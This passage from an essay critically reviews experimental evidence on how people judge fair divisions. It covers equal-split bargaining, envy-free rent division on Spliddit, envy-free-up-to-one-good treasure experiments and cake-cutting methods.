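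Herreiner and Puppe defend the rule with several statistical tests. They calculated how likely it was that so many agreements would fit the rule if pairs picked at random among the six ways of giving each partner two goods, and the probability was tiny in every round. But almost any sensible rule would predict agreements better than random choice. In one of the ranking rounds, the rule permitted four of the six divisions, and all 23 agreements fitted it.

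They also report that no combination of the other criteria explains more than 40 per cent of the variation in which divisions fit the rule. A regression on the money rounds gives more direct support for the condition about inequality. When the payoffs are equal, a division is about 39 percentage points more likely to be the agreement if it is Pareto optimal. Each Taler of inequality reduces that advantage by about one point, so it disappears at a gap of about 40 Talers. This is good evidence that bargainers accept some waste to reduce inequality, though it doesn't show that they begin with the equal split. Herreiner and Puppe warn readers to treat the regressions with great care.

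Herreiner and Puppe looked for evidence of this in the messages that partners sent each other. Of the 19 pairs that agreed on (46, 75), 13 had mentioned the equal split, and six of those had remarked that both partners would do better than under it. These six seem to have followed the rule. The ranking rounds offer less support. In the two that they examined, 38 pairs moved to a division better for both, but only 15 had mentioned the division with equal ranks.

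All 22 pairs that kept the equal split mentioned it in their messages, but only four discussed a gain for both partners, and they rejected it. The other 18 may have considered such a gain without writing about it, or may never have found one.

### Do people expect a refusal?

Puppe also worked with Chmura, Kube and others on a rival explanation, that people pass up an unequal gain because they expect the other side to refuse it. In their paper, *Testing (Beliefs about) Social Preferences*, 402 people in Bonn each played a game once. Without communicating, two players each chose between an equal division, which paid both 225 points, and another division that usually paid both more. They received the payoffs only if their choices matched, and otherwise got just a fixed 1 euro for taking part.

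The table shows how many players chose the other division in the five versions that paid person 2 exactly 250, with 20 pairs in each.

| Payoffs for persons 1 and 2 | Chosen by person 1 | Chosen by person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 250, 250 | 70% | 65% |
| 325, 250 | 80% | 65% |
| 375, 250 | 50% | 70% |
| 400, 250 | 60% | 70% |
| 475, 250 | 65% | 75% |

Person 2 became slightly more willing to choose the larger payoffs as person 1's lead grew, whereas a dislike of inequality should have made person 2 less willing. Person 1, who stood to gain most, became less willing to choose them when the lead reached 125 points. Many players wrote afterwards that they had tried to guess what the other would do. Chmura and colleagues conclude that players' belief that others dislike inequality affects these choices more than their own dislike of it, and that the belief is often wrong.

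The evidence for this is thin. Among the 20 people in the role of person 1, support fell from 16 to 10, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. A second experiment with 61 pairs showed a similar fall in person 1's choices, but each pair faced different payoffs. The first row of the table is also hard to reconcile with any explanation based on inequality. (250, 250) is equal and better for both players, yet about a third of them chose 225, and 13 of the 20 pairs failed to match. Some players were evidently unsure what a stranger would do even when fairness gave nobody a reason to refuse.

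Other experiments confirm that expectations affect what people propose. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2005), in *Actions and Beliefs*, asked players in an ultimatum game how likely they thought the other side was to make various decisions. A model that used these stated expectations predicted choices better than one that assumed players' expectations were accurate. But people may expect a refusal because refusals are common. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. Doubling the first player's starting money cut the rate of trusting from 34 to 14 per cent and the rate of sharing from 44 to 20 per cent. The players' expectations fell similarly, so their pessimism was accurate in this game.

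A mistaken expectation should have mattered less for the pairs who bargained in Bonn, since they had ten minutes and could ask each other. But few of those who kept the equal split did ask, at least in their messages. Herreiner and Puppe also noticed that pairs seemed to agree on (46, 75) more easily when person 1 suggested it. This would fit with person 2 being reluctant to propose something that looked greedy, but Herreiner and Puppe did not analyse the pattern in detail.

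### Later bargaining experiments

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, tested the trade-off more systematically. At the University of East Anglia, 112 people bargained by chat in changing pairs, with two minutes for each of 22 problems. In each problem, a pair could choose from two or three divisions of points worth 5 pence each, and got nothing if they didn't agree. The table shows the results for problems with one alternative to the equal division. About 56 pairs faced each problem.

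| Equal division | Alternative | Equal | Alternative chosen | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternative is worse for one partner** | | | | |
| 80, 80 | 40, 120 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 70, 70 | 40, 120 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 60, 60 | 40, 120 | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 120 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| **Alternative is worse for neither** | | | | |
| 40, 40 | 40, 120 | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 50, 50 | 60, 70 | 2% | 98% | 0% |
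| 50, 50 | 60, 120 | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 50, 50 | 60, 240 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The results in the top half contradict the first step of Herreiner and Puppe's rule, under which bargainers keep an equal division whenever it is Pareto optimal. When pairs chose between (50, 50) and (40, 120), most chose (40, 120), although it made one partner poorer. In Bonn, whenever the equal division was Pareto optimal, its total was close to the largest available, so pairs there never had to give up a large joint gain to keep shares equal.

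In the bottom half, almost nobody gave up a gain to keep shares equal. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone offered 60 against a partner's 240 prefers (50, 50) if $a$ is above $\tfrac{1}{18}$. That threshold is nearly as low as the one in Bonn, yet none of the 56 pairs kept the (50, 50) division. When the equal division paid 40 each and the alternative paid 40 and 120, 93 per cent of pairs chose the alternative, although the poorer partner gained nothing from it. So the small size of the one-Taler gain can't fully explain the result in Bonn.

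Another problem limits how much these bargainers can have minded being behind. About 61 per cent of pairs preferred (40, 240) to (50, 50). The poorer partner could have refused and received nothing, so the deal must have been worth more than zero to them. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this means that $40 - 200a$ is positive, so $a$ is below one-fifth.

Galeotti and colleagues also found that equality attracts people partly as a compromise. When the only alternative was (40, 120), 32 per cent of pairs chose (50, 50), compared with 46 per cent when they could also choose (120, 40). A dislike of inequality can't explain the increase, because the inequality in each division stayed the same. Many pairs who didn't want to compromise used rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger share, and nearly all the losers kept their word.

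The equal split in Bonn was also a compromise between a division that favoured person 1 and one that favoured person 2. But in East Anglia, adding a second alternative raised support for a wasteful equal division to no more than 9 per cent.

*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports similar results from an earlier experiment at the same university. Pairs claimed discs with money values on a screen, and in most of the problems they could make shares equal only by leaving at least one disc unclaimed. With three discs worth 5 pounds each, between 6 and 11 per cent of pairs took one disc each and left the third, depending on the layout. When the choice was between 4 pounds each and a division worth 5 and 6 pounds, none of the 288 attempts ended with 4 pounds each.

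Isoni and colleagues suggest that their bargainers accepted inequality because the procedure was fair. Every disc was worth the same to both partners, so either could have ended up with more, whereas the values in Bonn gave the two partners different opportunities. Later results from East Anglia count against this explanation. In the problems with a single alternative, only one partner could get the larger share, yet pairs took the unequal gain at least as readily.

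A more likely explanation is how easily bargainers could see what they were giving up. In East Anglia they saw a short list of divisions or an unclaimed disc. In Bonn they had to match bundles across two lists of 15, with different values in each. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, since pairs who had only rankings searched similar lists and usually found the gain. But pairs who knew the money values could find two bundles worth exactly 45, and some may have stopped there because it looked like a solution. Pairs that agreed early were somewhat more likely to choose the equal split.

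## When do people call an envy-free division fair?

Envy-freeness came second to equality for both judges and bargainers in Bonn, but the goods there were only tokens that stood for cash. Housemates dividing bedrooms want the rooms themselves and seldom know exactly what a room is worth to anyone else, so rent division is a more natural test of a criterion that depends only on each person's own values. Gal, Mash and colleagues ran such a test in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (2016) with users of Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that proposes who should get which room and at what price.

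### Splitting the rent

On Spliddit, each housemate says how much each room is worth to them, and each person's values must add up to the total rent. If person $i$ values room $j$ at $v_{ij}$ and its price is $p_j$, taking the room gains them $v_{ij} - p_j$. An arrangement that gives person $i$ room $r_i$ is envy-free when

$$v_{i r_i} - p_{r_i} \ge v_{ij} - p_j \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every room } j.$$

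A lower rent can compensate someone for a worse room, so an envy-free arrangement always exists. Every such arrangement is also Pareto optimal.

There are usually many envy-free divisions, and some look very unfair. Gal and colleagues imagine three housemates with a total rent of 3 dollars. Each would pay 3 dollars for a different room and nothing for the other two. Charging one person 3 dollars and the others nothing is envy-free, because the free rooms are worthless to the person who pays. Charging everyone 1 dollar is also envy-free and seems much fairer.

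Their solution applies the maximin rule to what people gain. It assigns the rooms to maximize their total value, then picks the envy-free prices that maximize the smallest gain. Gal and colleagues proved that, of all envy-free prices, these also give the smallest gap between the largest and smallest gains. Spliddit has used this method since April 2015.

To find out what people thought of the maximin prices, the researchers invited 344 users to a study, and 46 took part for a flat 10 dollars. Each saw two envy-free solutions to their own rent problem in random order, one with arbitrary envy-free prices and one with the maximin prices. The rooms went to the same people in both. For privacy, they changed the other housemates' names and altered their values by up to 15 per cent.

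The table shows one of these problems, in dollars. The total rent is 6,000.

| Tenant | Value of own room | Arbitrary price | Gain | Maximin price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 2,403 | 2,382 | 21 | 2,059 | 344 |
| Bob | 2,908 | 2,722 | 186 | 2,564 | 344 |
| Claire | 1,721 | 896 | 825 | 1,377 | 344 |

At the arbitrary prices Hugo envied nobody, but he would have been equally well off in Bob's room. He valued that room at 2,743 dollars, so he would have gained 21 dollars there, the same as in his own. He commented, "It looks like I am overpaying."

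Participants rated each solution from 1 to 5 on how happy they were with their own room and price, and on how fair it was for the others. The average happiness rating was 3.19 with the arbitrary prices and 4.27 with the maximin prices. The average fairness rating was 2.82 with the arbitrary prices and 4.15 with the maximin prices.

Selfishness is unlikely to explain all of this. The rooms and the total rent are the same in both solutions, so if one tenant pays less, others must pay more. If people cared only about their own bill, and minded losses as much as they liked gains, the ratings from a typical group of tenants should have roughly cancelled out. The 46 participants may not have been typical, though, because the researchers could invite only people who had given Spliddit an email address.

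The maximin prices both raise the smallest gain and narrow the gap between housemates' gains, so it is harder to say what made them attractive. With two housemates, they always make the gains equal. Gal and colleagues think the gap mattered more. Across 1,303 real problems from the site, all with two to four housemates, the maximin prices reduced the gap by an average of 9 per cent of the rent but raised the smallest gain by only 4 per cent.

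Both solutions were envy-free, so the study can't show that people value envy-freeness itself. It does show that people can still find an envy-free arrangement unfair, and that their complaints were often about differences in gains, which envy-freeness does not account for.

### Envy-free up to one good

When there is no money to share, an envy-free division may not exist, so computer scientists have looked for weaker criteria that are easier to meet. The best known is "envy-free up to one good". A division meets it if, whenever someone envies another person, removing a single good from the envied bundle would end the envy. For every pair of people $i$ and $j$ there must be a good $g$ in $A_j$ such that

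$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \text{ without } g).$$

Nobody actually removes the good. The removal only measures how serious the envy is, and a division of this kind always exists.

The guarantee can be very weak, as an example from the 2022 experiment by Hosseini and colleagues shows.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D | Good E | Good F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
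| Person 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose person 1 gets A and E, person 2 gets C and D, and person 3 gets B and F. Their payoffs are 3, 2 and 3, and each would prefer either of the other bundles. The division is still envy-free up to one good. For example, person 1 values person 3's bundle at 6, but at only 2 without F. Giving C and F to person 1, B and E to person 2, and A and D to person 3 would more than double everyone's payoff and leave no envy.

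A stricter version requires the same removed good to satisfy everyone who envies a given bundle. The experiment also tested an approach that actually hides some goods. Suppose person 1 gets E and F, person 2 gets B and D, and person 3 gets A and C. Person 1 values their own bundle at 5 and person 3's at 6. If nobody else can see who has C, person 1 sees person 3 holding only A, which is worth 2, and so sees no reason for envy.

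Hosseini and colleagues asked 360 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine that they were pirates. Each person answered twelve questions, and in each one could keep their own bundle of treasure or swap it for another pirate's. One group of 120 saw divisions that were envy-free up to one good, another saw the stricter version, and a third saw divisions with up to two hidden goods. The third group knew that the hidden goods might be in other pirates' chests or lost at sea.

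The table compares how often the groups swapped. A figure of 0.5 would mean that the hidden-goods group swapped half as often as the other group.

| Questions | Compared with envy-free up to one good | Compared with the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Another bundle was worth more | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The person's own bundle was worth most | 0.51 | 4.5 |

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that people see divisions with hidden goods as fairer. Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions. At least three of the twelve divisions in the hidden-goods group were fully envy-free and hid nothing, while for the ordinary one-good criterion the researchers deliberately chose divisions that needed many removals. But people in the hidden-goods group also swapped much less often when a swap would have left them better off.

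Participants who kept their bundles did not necessarily think them fair. All participants could earn a 50-cent bonus, which doubled their pay, if their bundles were worth enough in total, and the tutorial taught them that the most valuable bundle was the right choice. When they could see all the goods, they needed only arithmetic to find that bundle. People who saw the stricter version swapped 50 times as often when a swap would benefit them as when it wouldn't. With hidden goods, they swapped only 3.8 times as often when it would benefit them, so people were often unsure which bundle was best. Some said they never swapped because keeping their bundle was the safest choice.

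Participants who swapped weren't always objecting to the division. One participant said that in real life they wouldn't swap "because it would be unfair to the other person". The low swap rate in the hidden-goods group is probably better evidence of caution than of satisfaction. Hiding goods can also keep people from finding out that they have the worse bundle, just as neither of Jacob's sons learned what the other had inherited.

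### Is your share acceptable?

Hosseini and colleagues removed the bonus in their 2025 experiment and paid 150 people a flat dollar each to judge ten divisions of treasure among four pirates. Each division gave the participant one of seven kinds of bundle.

| Kind of division | What the participant's bundle is worth to them |
|---|---|
| Envy-free | At least as much as any other bundle |
| Envy-free up to one good | Less than another bundle, but not once one good is removed from that bundle |
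| Proportional | At least a quarter of the treasure |
| Proportional up to one good | Less than a quarter, but one more good would bring it up to a quarter |
| Maximin share | Less than a quarter, but at least as much as they could guarantee by splitting the treasure into four bundles and getting the worst |
| Small | Just below the maximin share |
| Large | At least half the treasure |

Thirty people saw only their own bundle and the total value of everything else, and said whether their share was acceptable. They accepted 85 per cent of the proportional bundles and 78 per cent of those that were proportional up to one good. Only the small bundles were accepted significantly less often than the rest, so people seemed willing to accept somewhat less than a quarter of the value of all the goods.

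Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the one-good version of proportionality may be the most useful in practice, because it can always be achieved and people accepted it about as often. But the study was too small to show that people don't mind the difference. Each person judged two bundles of each kind, so the percentages represent 51 and 47 acceptances out of 60. If the true rates were 7 points apart, a study would need about 480 answers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

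The other four groups saw every bundle. Two of these groups also learned how much each of the other pirates valued their own bundle and the participant's.

| What people saw | Question | Accepted or kept their bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Own bundle only | Is your share acceptable? | 69% |
| All bundles | Is your share acceptable? | 81% |
| All bundles | Keep or swap? | 34% |
| All bundles and others' values | Is your share acceptable? | 65% |
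| All bundles and others' values | Keep or swap? | 28% |

Hosseini and colleagues infer from the first two rows that people find their share fairer when they can see everyone's bundle, but the higher rate in the second row may only reflect the absence of small bundles. The group that saw only their own bundles also judged small and large ones, while the other groups judged the two kinds of envy-free division instead. For the three kinds that all groups judged, showing every bundle made no significant difference.

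The question itself made a much clearer difference: the figure fell by more than half when people could ask for a swap.

### Why the swap question favours envy-freeness

Over the whole experiment, people accepted or kept their bundle most often when the division was envy-free. But envy-free divisions did significantly better than proportional ones only when the researchers asked about swapping. When they asked whether a share was acceptable, envy-free divisions did significantly better than just one of the four alternatives in each group. That alternative was envy-freeness up to one good when others' values were hidden and proportionality up to one good when they were shown.

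This pattern follows from the definitions. In an envy-free division, no other bundle is worth more to the participant, so someone who wants as much treasure as possible keeps what they have. In a proportional division, another pirate may hold a better bundle, in which case the same person will ask for it. Envy-freeness therefore scores best on the swap question even if nobody cares about fairness.

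Most participants did behave like treasure hunters. Those who saw only their own values took 190 of the 224 chances (85 per cent) to swap for a bundle worth more to them, but only 8 of the 289 chances to accept a less valuable one. The pay was the same whatever they chose, so they weren't after money. They may have thought getting the best bundle was the point of the game.

The researchers asked whether a bundle was acceptable, rather than whether it was fair, because they expected people to understand "fair" differently. But people can accept a share they don't think is fair. Several participants commented that their own bundle was acceptable but that this didn't make the division fair for the whole crew. Hosseini makes the same distinction between what is fair for oneself and what is fair for everyone. So neither question measures exactly what a theory of justice is about.

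Language models also tend to follow the wording of the question, even though they have no use for the goods being divided. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to language models and examined the reasoning of three of them. When every bundle and value was visible, the swap question led these models to reason about their own payoff, while the acceptability question led them to check for proportionality or envy-freeness. The models called envy-free divisions fair much more often than people did, while people rated the maximin share and envy-freeness up to one good about equally. The models matched individual participants' answers only 55 to 67 per cent of the time.

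### When others' values are unknown

Herreiner and Puppe guessed that envy-freeness matters more when people know little about one another. The 2025 experiment allows a rough test of this, because only some groups saw the other pirates' values.

The answers to the swap question fit the guess. Envy-free divisions beat each of the four alternatives in both groups, but by more when others' values were hidden. The chi-squared statistics, which are based on equal numbers of answers, were at least twice as large in that group. But self-interest alone gives envy-free divisions a lead on this question. The answers about acceptability don't support the guess, since envy-free divisions had no clear lead over proportional ones in either group.

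Showing others' values lowered acceptance from 81 to 65 per cent. This may be because people could now see how much better off the others were and judged their own shares against that. One participant reported going by how the others valued the participant's share. That explanation would fit what happened in Bonn, where everyone could see the payoffs and bargainers mostly equalised them. These results don't show that people cared more about envy when they couldn't see the payoffs.

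People who knew the others' values also made fewer selfish swaps, taking 72 per cent of the chances, compared with 85 per cent for people who saw only their own values. Confusion could explain this, as some people may have mistaken another pirate's value for their own. By the reported figures, the group that knew the others' values made roughly 216 swaps, of which 134 helped the participant at the other's expense, 19 helped both and 7 helped only the other. Most of the remaining 56 or so must have helped neither, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose such a swap on purpose. This group also took longer over each question.

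A better test would hide and reveal values while asking impartial judges which division is fair. None of these studies did this.

### Does the method matter?

In all the experiments above, someone else had already worked out the division. People may judge the same bundle differently if they helped to decide who got it. In a 2017 study that Hosseini and colleagues describe, Lee and Baykal compared Spliddit's proposals with divisions that groups reached by discussion. Participants thought Spliddit's proposal less fair about a third of the time. Lee and Baykal attribute this to algorithms leaving out people's participation, their power over one another and their willingness to give something up.

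A 2019 study by Lee and colleagues started from divisions that Spliddit had made envy-free up to one good. Explaining the method and its results did not make people see the divisions as fairer, but letting people change them did. The changes may have improved the divisions, for instance by accounting for wishes that the values assigned to the goods didn't capture. People also tend to overvalue what they helped make, which psychologists call the IKEA effect.

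More complicated methods have a mixed record. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990) described how a family used an auction-like method to divide inherited silver. Most of the heirs didn't fully understand it, but they regarded it as equitable. Schneider and Krämer (2004) compared two complicated methods with simply having one person divide the goods and the other choose. The complicated methods produced fairer and less wasteful results when participants had to follow the rules, but lost most of that advantage when participants could depart from them.

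Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2011) found that people rated divisions made by simple methods, such as taking turns to pick, as fairer than those made by methods with stronger mathematical guarantees. The 39 pairs in the experiment divided six gift certificates, each worth 10 dollars at a different business. The researchers attribute the result to a preference for everyone getting the same number of things. With these goods, an equal number also meant an equal amount of money, so the result may not hold when heirs divide a piano and a set of spoons. In an earlier study, they gave two other reasons why people can be disappointed by methods with such guarantees. People's preferences change between stating them and seeing the result, and the value of a good can depend on what comes with it.

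The most favourable evidence for envy-free methods comes from *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018), in which students cut imaginary cakes at the University of Essex. Each cake was a line, parts of which were worth nothing to the student. The students played against computers that always cut honestly, but weren't told this. After each round they saw what every piece was worth by their own values, so they could check for envy.

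In cut-and-choose, one person cuts the cake into two pieces they value equally and the other picks one. If the cutter is honest, neither envies the other. The "last diminisher" method works for larger groups. Someone cuts off a piece they consider a fair fraction, everyone else may trim it in turn, and the last person to cut or trim it takes it and leaves. This guarantees each honest player a proportional share, but someone who leaves early may later envy another person's piece.

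Of the 131 students who answered the questionnaire, 82 per cent called ordinary cut-and-choose fair or very fair, and 88 per cent said the same about a version in which both people cut. Only 47 per cent called the last diminisher method fair or very fair, and 43 per cent said the same about a similar method with a moving knife. The students also experienced envy less often with the two methods they more often called fair. It arose in 7 and 18 per cent of rounds with the two versions of cut-and-choose, and in about half or more with the other two methods.

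However, students used cut-and-choose in pairs, and the last diminisher and the moving knife in groups of three or four. With two players, every proportional division is also envy-free, so these ratings can't show that students preferred envy-freeness to proportionality. They may have liked getting half a cake better than getting a third or a quarter.

Comparing methods for three people avoids this problem. The Selfridge–Conway method, which adds a trimming step to keep all three free of envy, caused envy in 29 per cent of rounds, compared with 49 per cent for the last diminisher and 64 per cent for the moving knife. It caused some envy because students often cut dishonestly to try to get more. When students could name the fairest methods, 36 named Selfridge–Conway, 11 the moving knife and 4 the last diminisher. But the researchers had introduced Selfridge–Conway as "Super Fair", and they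 admit that the name may have influenced the answers. When asked directly whether Selfridge–Conway was fairer than all the others, 56 per cent said yes, which could easily be chance. Kyropoulou and colleagues published the work in 2022 with a second experiment. They concluded more cautiously that the students' strategies removed the guarantee of no envy, but that the evidence still suggested envy-free methods were fairer.

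When asked, 48 per cent of the students said they would rather have bargained directly with the other players, while 29 per cent preferred one of the methods. Some thought that the person with the worst piece could have argued for a better one. Others wanted to know what everybody liked before deciding what was fair, but the experiment had withheld that information in most rounds.
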